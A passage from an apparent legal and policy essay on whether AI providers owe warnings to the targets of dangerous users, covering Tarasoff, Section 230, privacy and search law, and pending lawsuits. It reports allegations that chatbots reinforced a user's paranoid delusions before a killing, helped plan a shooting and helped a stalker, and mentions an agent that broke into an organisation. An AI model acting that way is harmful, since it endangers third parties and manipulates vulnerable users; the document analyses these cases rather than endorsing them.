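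OpenAI didn't face most of the difficulties that would slow a warning about a user. It knew which organisation its agent had broken into, it didn't have to guess at anybody's intentions, and it had no customer's privacy to protect. But the message was embarrassing, which gave it a reason to hesitate. A deadline that started on 12 August would have removed most of the 29 days, but none of the 54 days before them. The agency itself caused the final day and a half of delay, which a phone call to its security team would probably have avoided, since the team has analysts on duty around the clock.

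### Finding the right person to warn

A prompt may not identify the target. The user who asks about the dental firm by name makes the target easy to identify, but another user may write only "my ex" or "the guy who got me fired", or give a common name and no town. A provider that guesses may frighten a stranger and leave the real target unprotected. The police can often work out who "my ex" is once they have the user's name, so a provider that can't identify the target with confidence should tell the police and leave the warning to them.

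The experiments suggest that providers shouldn't send warnings to an organisation's general inbox. Calling whoever is listed is also risky, because the user may work there. A call to the accounts department about a planned invoice fraud might reach the person planning it. The provider should therefore ask for an owner or senior manager who isn't mentioned in the conversations, and decide with that person who else needs to know.

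### Fiction and lawful security tests

In the earlier invented example, strict human review left 720 users who were planning violence and about 10,000 who weren't. If the provider warned a target in every case, it would frighten about 14 people needlessly for each one in real danger. Some of them might move house, stop going to work or buy a gun because a user was writing a thriller. Apple limits this harm by sending notices only when it has high confidence, though it admits that it can never be certain. An AI provider would need a similarly high threshold before it told a private person that somebody might want to kill them.

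Wrong warnings about computer intrusions do much less damage. At the invented rates used earlier, 74 per cent of flags with a named live target and no sign of permission were right, so about one warning in four would be wrong. Many of those would concern a lawful security test, which the targeted firm could confirm in a few minutes. Some companies hide a test from their own technical staff to see whether they notice it, which is another reason to ring somebody senior.

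### Violent partners

A warning can make things worse when the danger comes from a partner or former partner. An abuser who knows the passcode to the target's phone could read the message first, and may punish the target for it or attack sooner. Apple designed its notices, which arrive by email and text message, for people targeted by spies, and those people usually don't live with the spy.

When British police learn of a real and immediate threat to someone's life but can't yet arrest the suspect, they give the person under threat an Osman warning, named after a 1998 case at the European Court of Human Rights. The warning usually comes with advice on staying safe. Under a separate scheme in England and Wales, often called Clare's Law, the police can tell someone about their partner's violent past. They first consider whether telling the person would put them in more danger, and they aim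 to do it face to face, at a safe time and place.

An AI provider in another country can't do any of that. A therapist with a duty to warn has usually met the patient and may know a good deal about the household, but the provider doesn't know whether the target lives with the user, who else reads the target's messages, or whether the target has somewhere to go. So in cases of possible domestic violence, the provider should contact the police or a specialist service instead of the target. The main exception would be an emergency in which the police don't respond.

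### Attackers and investigations

Warnings can also alert attackers that somebody has noticed them. Google sends its notices in batches, at times unrelated to when it detected the attacks, so that hackers can't work out which of their actions gave them away. Apple doesn't explain what caused a particular notice. But batched warnings arrive later, and unexplained ones are harder to act on. The delay would matter little against a stalker who has been planning for months, but it could make a warning useless against the intruders in Anthropic's September report, who sometimes stole data within three hours.

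The concern about tipping off the user is weaker for AI providers. A provider that has decided to warn a target has usually also decided to close the user's account, which the user will notice immediately, so the warning reveals little more. But the order matters, because a provider that bans the user on Friday and calls the firm the following Wednesday gives the user five days to move to another service and finish what they were doing.

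Warning the target could interfere with an investigation, for example when the police are watching a group and want its members to keep talking. Most US states' data breach laws let the police ask a company to delay its notice if the notice would interfere with a criminal investigation, and a notification duty for AI providers could have the same exception. The delay would need a short time limit, because the police's interest in catching the attacker can conflict with the target's safety.

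The provider can often give useful advice without revealing anything. Advising the dental firm to confirm any change of bank details by phone this month would protect it, and the fraudster would learn almost nothing even if a friend in the accounts department passed the advice on. This is harder when a user is planning violence, because the useful facts are often who, where and when.

### A user who sues the provider

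If the provider warns the dental firm that a named person is planning to defraud it, and that person was actually writing a training course on fraud, the person may lose a job or a customer and may sue for defamation. American courts generally give some protection to people who pass on a warning in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it. The sender can lose that protection by knowing the warning was false or telling more people than necessary, and its limits vary from state to state. A provider that expects to send thousands of warnings would have reason to fear being sued over the few that are mistaken.

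Apple avoids most of this problem by not saying who was behind an attack. Defamation requires a statement that people can connect with a particular person, so a warning that describes the plan but doesn't identify the user is much safer for both the provider and an innocent user. In a small trade, though, the details may be enough to identify the user. If a firm dismissed one person last month and the warning mentions a grievance over a dismissal, its staff will know who is meant.

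Leaving out the name also protects people whose accounts someone else was using, such as the owners of the keys that the French-speaking activist stole. The police can check who was using the account before they name anyone. When the target needs the name to stay safe, as a stalking victim might, the provider could give it to the police and let them decide whether to pass it on.

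## The duty to protect in tort law, and the lawsuits against AI companies

A user whom a provider wrongly accuses can sue for defamation. People harmed by a dangerous user may also want to sue the provider for not disclosing what it knew. No US statute specifically gives them the right to sue an AI company for this, so they have to persuade a court that the company owed them a duty of care. The obvious precedent is *Tarasoff*, the 1976 California decision about a therapist's duty to a woman his patient meant to kill.

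### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go into a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help, first in conversation and then by letter. Officers picked Poddar up, thought he seemed rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and told staff not to have Poddar confined. Poddar, who had persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share a flat with him near her home, killed her on 27 October.

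These facts come from her parents' complaint. The Supreme Court of California had to take them as true in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) because there had been no trial. According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, a later review, word of the threat had in fact reached her family through the police. The parties settled after the ruling, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

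Moore told the police, as a reporting duty would have required, and they met Poddar and released him. But according to Tarasoff's parents, the therapists did not warn her or anyone likely to warn her.

The court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient seriously endangers somebody "incurs an obligation to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". To impose this duty, it had to find a special relationship between the therapists and either the dangerous person or the victim. The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court decided that their relationship with Poddar was enough. It relied partly on older cases that held doctors liable for not warning a patient's family about a contagious disease.

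The parents also sued the police officers and lost. The officers knew about the threat and had held Poddar in custody, but knowing about a danger was not enough to make somebody liable for it. The parents had to show a relationship between Poddar and the police that created a duty to Tarasoff, and they could not.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that therapists need only the ordinary skill of their profession and aren't negligent merely because a prediction is wrong. In any case, Poddar's therapists had predicted correctly. The court added that a warning is far less drastic than locking a patient up, and called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

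That judgment concerned one patient and one warning. At the invented rates used earlier, an AI provider would give about 14 unnecessary warnings for each necessary one. Warnings may still be justified, but the harm from unnecessary ones would be much greater.

### From one ruling to 46 states

California's legislature wrote the duty into a statute in 1985. The statute limited liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, which removed most of the court's "should have determined" standard. A 2013 amendment changed the wording from a duty to warn and protect to a duty to protect.

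Lior counts 29 states that now make the duty mandatory, 17 permissive states that let therapists disclose a threat but don't require it, and four that recognise neither version. AI providers in the United States are in roughly the same position as therapists in a permissive state, since federal law lets them disclose some emergencies but doesn't penalise them for not doing so.

Courts have disagreed about how identifiable the victim must be. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said that if released he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood. The county released him and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no particular child. In the same year a federal court in Nebraska, in *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck*, let a claim proceed over a psychiatric patient who had fired into a crowded nightclub,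 though nobody could have named his victims beforehand. A user who tells a chatbot about attacking an unnamed school falls between these two cases, because the provider can't name a victim but the police might be able to work out the school.

The statutes required less than many therapists had feared. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* concluded that a warning alone always discharged the duty, and that no state required a therapist to have the patient committed. Even so, *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found that the duty still caused "concern, even anxiety" among clinicians thirty years after the ruling.

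### Would it fit an AI company?

Lior argues that courts could extend the duty to AI companies, and that in one respect this would be easier than imposing it on therapists was. Therapists owe their patients strict confidentiality, which *Tarasoff* forced them to break, while AI companies owe their users much less. Under a duty to protect, a jury could also consider the familiar question of whether the company acted reasonably once it had seen the warning signs. It wouldn't have to decide whether a model that nobody fully understands is a defective product.

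The point about confidentiality is true today, but it is not a very secure basis for a duty to protect. Lior acknowledges that critics often treat weak digital privacy as a failure of the law. If legislators strengthened privacy protections, this part of the case for a duty would weaken.

Lior's first worry is that the reviewers at AI companies have no clinical training. This is a legal problem as well as a problem of accuracy. In *Tarasoff*, the standards of the profession determined when a therapist should have seen the danger, but chatbot reviewers have no profession to supply such standards. A court might use the company's own written criteria instead, but that would give companies a reason to keep them vague.

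The number of users is a problem too, since a therapist sees dozens of patients while a large provider has hundreds of millions of users. That is partly why Lior prefers the narrow duty described earlier, which begins only after a flag and a human review.

The special relationship may be the hardest part. An AI company will say that it resembles the campus police, who learned of a threat but had no other tie to the man who made it. Victims can reply that the officers met Poddar briefly, whereas a user may confide for months in a chatbot that the company designed to keep the conversation going. The victims' argument looks strong against a company that sells a chatbot as a companion or counsellor, but weak against one that sells API access to a software firm.

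### Edwards's study of homicides

A duty to warn is supposed to prevent killings. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found that it may cause some.

States adopted these laws in different years, and some made them mandatory while others didn't. Edwards used this variation in a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself before and after the change and accounts for nationwide changes in each year. A state that has always had more violence than its neighbours therefore doesn't distort the result. Edwards found that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5 per cent, which would be 20 more deaths a year in a state with 400 homicides.

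Edwards's explanation is that patients who expect a therapist to break their confidence may forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. An early draft also suggested that therapists might avoid the patients most at risk.

Edwards reported the same 5 per cent in a 2011 dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, and said that the result had survived changes to the model and falsification tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. The figure attached to the 2010 draft was higher, at 9 per cent. Behar (2010) reposted the draft's abstract in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* and concluded that such warnings amount to malpractice. The fall from 9 to 5 per cent suggests that the estimate is sensitive to how it is calculated, though estimates often shrink as researchers revise their work.

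Nobody seems to have published a direct challenge to the study or a replication, but there is reason to doubt the size of the effect. If people who might otherwise have been in treatment commit one in ten homicides, the law would have to increase their killings by half to raise all homicides by 5 per cent, though many of them had probably never heard of it. Economists have also shown since 2014 that models of this type can mislead when places adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over time. And American homicide rates rose and fell steeply in the late 1980s and the 1990s, soon after many states had adopted these laws, so a regional crime wave could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

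The mechanism may not apply to chatbots anyway. It depends on people giving up something that was making them less violent, as psychotherapy plausibly does. There is no comparable evidence that telling a chatbot about violent thoughts has that effect. If a new law makes a user stop doing so, the clearest loss is that the provider can no longer see the danger. But a chatbot might have persuaded someone without a therapist to get help, and a law that frightened that person into silence could do the kind of harm that Edwards describes.

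### Staying silent and helping

Suits against AI companies usually allege both that the company saw the danger and told nobody, and that its product helped or encouraged the attacker. A reporting duty would address only the first allegation.

The rule that people needn't protect strangers from each other applies only to bystanders. *Tarasoff* repeats the older principle that defendants owe care to everyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers. A company whose chatbot encouraged a killer is arguably not a bystander, in which case the victims don't need to show a special relationship.

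| | The company stayed silent | The product helped or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Special relationship | Usually necessary | Usually unnecessary |
| Knowledge of this user | Staff knew of the danger, or should have | Not needed for a claim that the product was defective |
| Causation | A warning or report would probably have prevented the harm | The chatbot's replies contributed to the harm |
| What a company would change if it lost | Its rules for reporting and warning | The model and its safeguards |

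Some plaintiffs go further and accuse a company of aiding and abetting the crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim under an anti-terrorism statute, because the social media companies had offered the same service to everybody and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Tailoring replies to a user, as a chatbot does, looks more like participation than hosting a video does. But plaintiffs would probably still have to show that people at the company knew what the chatbot was helping the user do.

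### The cases so far

The largest group of cases comes from Tumbler Ridge. The law firm Edelson PC filed the first seven in a federal court in California on 29 April, with claims for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition (Edelson PC, 2026). The families allege that a specialist team at OpenAI concluded that Van Rootselaar posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, and that the leaders refused.

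OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its review had found no credible and imminent planning. If the families are right, the case looks a lot like *Tarasoff*, where the therapists had correctly predicted the killing and so couldn't argue that prediction is unreliable. If OpenAI is right, the families have to show that its staff should have seen the danger, which is harder without professional standards to judge the staff against.

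Thirty more plaintiffs, including survivors, sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs also allege that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations, including its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's government then filed its own suit. The premier blamed the new cases on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation.

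OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It says the witnesses and records are there and the case depends on local policing, mental-health care and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

On 3 December Judge Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT by 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had invoked the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. The finding leaves open whether the act applies, but it weakens a common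 explanation for why providers can't volunteer more information. The judge also described ChatGPT's replies to a troubled user who had identified herself as a minor as "a central issue", so the court is not treating these cases as only about whether OpenAI should have reported a user.

The estate of Suzanne Adams bases its case almost entirely on the claim that ChatGPT helped her killer. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after months of conversations in which, the estate says, ChatGPT fed his belief that she was plotting against him. Her executor, a bank, sued OpenAI, its chief executive and Microsoft in a California state court that December. In the complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, the bank alleges that the chatbot "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusions. No court seems to have ruled on the merits of the claim.

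Soelberg's own estate brought a parallel case in federal court over his suicide. On 13 April 2026 a judge refused to halt it in favour of the state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Unlike the claim that the product was defective, a failure-to-warn claim for Adams would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI had noticed her son.

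Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, including her husband, Tiru Chabba. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August. The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion.

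A woman suing as Jane Doe got the fastest result of any plaintiff. She alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner produce fake psychological reports, which he used to humiliate her. She also alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged him over "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer restored his account. OpenAI says that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of her situation, and she sued the next day. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported.

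That order gave one person roughly what a notification duty would, but only because she already knew who was stalking her and suspected that he was using ChatGPT. The owner of the dental firm in the invented example could not have gone to court on the Friday, because nothing had happened to the firm yet.

Lior also discusses the case of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father sued Google in March 2026. The father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew his son into a delusion, that his son attempted an attack near Miami airport before taking his own life, and that Google's systems had flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Although the plaintiff is the user's father, the alleged facts would equally raise the question of whether Google should have warned others.

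Almost all of this is still allegation. Edelson PC represents the plaintiffs in most of these cases and advertises for more clients, so its summaries present the plaintiffs' side at its strongest.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. Because of it, victims usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. The statute fits chatbots badly, because the user writes the question but the company's model writes the answer. A company could argue that the model only rearranges what the user and other people have written, but that is hard to argue about advice composed for one person.

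Claims that a company failed to warn someone raise a different difficulty, since what the user typed is certainly information from somebody else. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a networking website for models, alleging that the company knew two men were using the site to find women to rape and didn't warn its members. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Section 230 didn't bar her claim, because a warning would not have required the company to remove or edit anyone's posts. The court left open whether the company owed her a duty.

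Three years later, in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, the same court ruled for a website on both points. A man had died after buying drugs from someone he met on the site, and the court found that the site's neutral tools for connecting users did not create a duty of care to him. Plaintiffs suing an AI company will say that a chatbot isn't a neutral tool.

Courts have also become more willing to separate a product's design from its users' content. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok's features are addictive to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Chatbot makers have also used free speech as a defense. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. According to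 Futurism, the judge wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects an AI company from a lawsuit by a user's victim. If it doesn't, the companies can still argue that they owed the victim no duty. The *Tarasoff* court acknowledged that whether a duty exists is partly a policy choice, and the factors it listed include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, the burden on the defendant, and whether insurance is available. Foreseeability favours the victims where employees had read the conversations. The burden on the companies weighs against a duty, at least if that duty would cover accounts that nobody has looked at.

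### Lawsuits or a rule made in advance

Under tort law, a company decides for itself what to do and pays damages later if a court finds that it decided badly. This approach has some appeal for AI, because providers know much more than any legislature about what their software can detect. But that knowledge doesn't help them much if they can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable. More than six years passed between Tarasoff's death and the ruling that the therapists owed her a duty. Ten months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the parties are still arguing about which country's courts should hear the case.

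Lawsuits also mostly concern failures to report rather than mistaken reports. The families of people who died have strong reason to sue, and lawyers will take their cases for a share of the damages. Someone questioned by police for an evening over a short story has much less to claim and may never learn who reported them. If OpenAI lost all 37 Tumbler Ridge claims at a hypothetical average of $5 million each, it would owe $185 million. A report that costs $500 would then be worth sending if it had more than a 1 in 370,000 chance of averting such a loss, a far lower threshold than for the $5 million fine used earlier.

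The negligence standard should soften this, since a company that reviewed an account with reasonable care but misjudged it isn't liable. How much it helps depends on whether jurors can disregard the outcome. They will have read the killer's conversations knowing about the killing, but won't have read the thousands of similar conversations that didn't lead to violence. A legislature can at least consider all of these conversations before it chooses a threshold.

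The threat of being sued also gives providers little reason to warn anyone about small harms, such as fraud and most break-ins. After a shooting, the victims' families are likely to find out that the shooter used a chatbot. But a firm that loses $48,000 to a false invoice will probably never learn that a provider foresaw the fraud, and if it did, a lawsuit could cost more than the loss.

Lawsuits make more facts public than bank-style reporting would. The allegations about who overruled whom at OpenAI, and now the conversations themselves, became public because people sued. Under bank-style reporting, a report about Van Rootselaar would have stayed secret.

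A statute can also penalize companies for their chatbots' help with crimes rather than for failing to report users. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. A company could comply with such a law by making its model refuse more often, without reporting dangerous users to anyone.

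California combined the two approaches for therapists. The courts created the duty, and the 1985 statute then defined what triggers it and which steps satisfy it. A therapist who takes those steps can't be held liable for not doing more. Under a similar statute for AI providers, OpenAI would have known in June 2025 whom to call. But the statute would have helped the families in Tumbler Ridge only if what Van Rootselaar had written counted as a serious threat against identifiable people.

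## Privacy, search law and the incentive not to look

US privacy law limits what a provider may disclose about its users, so a statute requiring OpenAI to call the police about Van Rootselaar in June 2025 would also have had to make that disclosure legal. The Constitution limits what the government can make a provider search for. A reporting duty is easiest to defend in court if it covers only what providers already know, but such a duty gives them a reason to stop looking for dangerous users.

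### What a provider may disclose today

The main federal privacy statute here is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part restricts intercepting messages in transit. Another part, the Stored Communications Act, bars companies that carry or store customers' messages from disclosing the contents unless an exception applies. "Contents" includes the meaning of a message as well as its exact words, so the ban also covers summaries.

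| Exception | Who may receive the contents | A planned shooting | The fraud on the dental firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency: the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | A government body | Yes, if the danger is urgent | No, because only money is at risk |
| Consent | Anyone the user agreed to | Yes, if the terms of service allow it | Yes, if the terms of service allow it |
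| Protection of the provider's own rights or property | Anyone | Yes if the provider is the target, otherwise arguable | Arguable |
| Contents that the provider came across inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime | The police | Doubtful, since the provider's software was looking for them | Doubtful |

The emergency exception covers some computer break-ins. An attacker who locks a hospital's files may delay surgery, so a provider could reasonably believe that lives are in danger. Listing a retailer's exposed computers endangers nobody's life. Even when the target is a hospital, reconnaissance happens early in the attack, and the provider would have to believe that the danger couldn't wait.

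OpenAI's policy on police requests, which Van Dort quotes, uses almost the same words as the emergency exception. That may partly explain why OpenAI's reviewers were looking for "credible and imminent planning" in 2025. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so it could now report people whose plans are months away, and it would probably have to rely on consent for those reports.

It is also unclear whether the emergency exception would have let OpenAI give the conversations directly to the Canadian police, because the act defines a "governmental entity" as an American one. Anthropic reported the South Korean user to the FBI, which avoids the problem.

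Consent may be a broad exception. After a US court convicted Carsten Rosenow of attempted child sexual exploitation, he sued Facebook and Yahoo for giving his messages to the authorities. In *Rosenow v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the disclosures were lawful for three separate reasons. The companies had made them in child-abuse reports, he had agreed to terms of service that reasonably alerted him that they might happen, and the companies were protecting their own rights and property by preventing the use of their services for such crimes. If courts read consent the same way for chatbots, Anthropic's privacy policy would probably let it tell the police about the fraud on the dental firm, because the policy allows disclosures to prevent serious harm to property.

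That ruling is weak support, however, because the court designated it as non-precedential and Rosenow represented himself. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto (2025) notes that lawyers often question whether a privacy policy is enough to establish consent.

Warning the target is harder than telling the police, because the emergency exception covers only government bodies. The act lets a provider give any private person a customer's name and other account records, but not the contents of communications. So the provider could tell the dental firm who the user is but not what the user wrote, while an anonymous warning would do the reverse.

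### Whether the act covers chatbots

Lawyers disagree about whether any of these rules apply to chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that they do. For more than twenty years, courts have treated what people send to a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer receives it, and typed search queries as the contents of a communication. On that reasoning, a user's prompts and the model's replies are contents too. In 2025, a federal agent cited the act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied a template.

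Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel at a 2026 privacy conference also thought the act probably covers many chatbots, but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. In 2024, a California Court of Appeal ruled on a murder defendant's request for records from Meta and Snap. It held that the companies fell outside the act because they used customers' data for their own business purposes. The same reasoning would apply to the many AI companies that train models on their users' conversations. The digital-rights group EFF asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. Judge Corley's finding in the Tumbler Ridge cases that OpenAI had not shown the act applies to ChatGPT adds to the doubt.

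If the act doesn't apply, a provider can warn a target without needing an exception, though state law and its own promises to users may still restrict it. But the act also requires the police to get a warrant for most stored messages, so users would lose that protection too.

Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, want Congress to require a warrant whenever the government compels a company to hand over the contents of communications. They also want Congress to clarify that key exceptions in the act allow companies to disclose contents but don't require them to. A duty to report dangerous users would require disclosure, so Congress would need to write it into the act, as it did for child-abuse reports.

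### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, but not by private companies. If an Anthropic employee reads a conversation for the company's own reasons and then phones a sheriff, the government has not searched anything, so prosecutors can use what the employee found.

The answer can change if the government requires or encourages the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that the government wanted the tests done and the results shared with it. The Court then upheld the tests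 as reasonable safety measures. A law that forced providers to scan conversations for planned crimes would resemble the compulsory tests.

Rosenow had made this argument in his criminal case, saying that the child-abuse reporting law had turned Facebook and Yahoo into government agents. He lost in 2022. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors* explains that the court found the law requires a company to report evidence it uncovers but not to search for it. De Mello Barreto quotes the court's line that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The child-abuse law survives partly because companies can choose not to search.

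The body that receives the reports can also conduct a search. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), another federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent, and that it had conducted a search when it opened an email whose attachments nobody at the email company had viewed. A tipline for threats would probably have the same status. Van Dort's proposal would send software flags to the tipline, so its experts could be the first people to read the conversations and might need a warrant to do so. Courts disagree about whether an automatic match to a known abuse image removes the need for a warrant. A flag that marks a conversation as worrying gives much less information about its contents than an image match, which shows almost exactly what the file contains.

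The usual remedy for an unconstitutional search is that prosecutors can't use the evidence. That would matter much more in prosecuting a fraudster than in preventing a shooting, because the police could still visit the user. A court could also block the whole statute before it took effect.

### Bank records or private papers

Banks can report customers without a warrant because the Supreme Court gives bank records little protection. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. De Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped the Act survive: the government needed legal process to see the records banks had to keep, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear link to law enforcement. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques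 and deposit slips because they voluntarily give these documents to the bank.

The Court took a different view of phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police conducted a search when they got seven days of a suspect's records from a phone company, because the records were far more revealing than a bank's and people can hardly avoid creating them. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a warrant to get Google's location data for every phone nearby. The Court held that getting even two hours of a person's data is a search. It compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even though a company stores them.

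Chatbot conversations look much more like emails than like deposit slips. The bank in the dental firm's case knows that the decorator received $48,000 and sent $46,000 abroad, while a chatbot company may know what a user thinks about a marriage, an illness or a boss. De Mello Barreto thought the weakest point in the case for protecting chatbot conversations was that users choose to type them, whereas phones record locations automatically. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court later rejected a similar argument against protecting the data of users who choose to switch on Google's location service.

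An essay published by Best Lawyers also relies on *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court ruled that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails stored by a provider. The essay argues that prompts are contents in exactly the same sense.

No court is yet bound to hold that users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published shortly before *Chatrie*, found no federal decision on the question. The ACLU of Massachusetts cautions that the remarks about emails in *Chatrie* were not part of the ruling.

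Two other decisions favour the government. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to a Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. In January 2026, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, the judge in a copyright case against OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT users' privacy interests were weaker than those of people on wiretapped calls, because they had given their words to the company voluntarily. The dispute was over evidence in a civil case, so the ruling has little bearing on what the police may do.

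If conversations are protected, even a reporting duty that doesn't require searching becomes harder to defend. A user could argue that a law forcing a provider to hand over a private conversation is a warrantless search, just as a police demand would be. That argument is weaker against the child-abuse law, because nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in an illegal image, but a conversation about violence is usually legal. The 2022 *Rosenow* ruling favours the government on this point, but it predates *Chatrie* and concerned companies that had chosen to search.

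The Supreme Court said its decision still allows searches without a warrant in emergencies. So a duty to report urgent threats to life would have strong legal support, and a duty to report small frauds would have much less. For computer intrusions, a provider could reduce the legal risk by reporting the account, the internet addresses and the name of the target, and leaving the police to get a warrant for the conversations.

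### Canada and Europe

Canada's privacy statute for businesses is more permissive than the American one. It lets a company disclose personal information to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must promptly tell the user in writing. It also lets companies report suspected crimes to the police and, in some circumstances, share information with another organisation to prevent fraud. So a Canadian provider could probably warn the dental firm.

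The Department of Justice Canada lists freedom of expression, liberty and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that Bill C-34 may affect. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms doesn't protect violence or threats of violence as expression, so a user who threatens a school has much less protection than one who asks about past shootings. A law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. The government can limit these rights if it shows that the limit is reasonable and justified in a free and democratic society.

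Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill, argues in an Epoch Times opinion article that it would fail in practice. He expects companies facing penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue to monitor every conversation and send the police weak cases to be safe. The bill would make services interrupt chats in which users express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, so he is right that companies would have to scan lawful conversations to find those chats. His claim about police reports is less convincing, because the part of the bill he cites would only require companies to disclose whatever criteria they have for making them.

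The European Union's data-protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for passing on personal data. A statutory duty to report would provide one, and the law also recognises that a company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes. But the same law discourages companies from keeping data longer than they need, which limits how much a reviewer can look back at. The Digital Services Act forbids governments to place the services it covers under a general duty to monitor users, so its duty to report threats to life applies only when a company happens to learn of one.

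### How a company avoids knowing

A reporting duty that applies only when a provider has actual knowledge avoids most of the constitutional problem, but it also gives providers a financial reason not to look. In the earlier invented example of a billion users, human reviewers wrongly dismissed 180 people who were planning violence. Suppose that one in ten of them carries out an attack, that courts decide the provider knew because an employee had read the conversation, and that the fine is $5 million per attack. The provider would owe $90 million, on top of the $10 million it would cost to review the flags at $60 an hour. A competitor with no monitoring software and no reviewers would owe nothing under the same law.

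De Mello Barreto warns that a duty of this kind may discourage monitoring, and lists ways in which a company could put conversations out of its own reach:

- It could run the model on the user's own device.
- It could encrypt conversations. Some companies are developing methods that let a model compute on data it can't read in plain form.

It could also delete conversations within hours, which would prevent reviewers from connecting Monday's question about the dental firm with Friday's.

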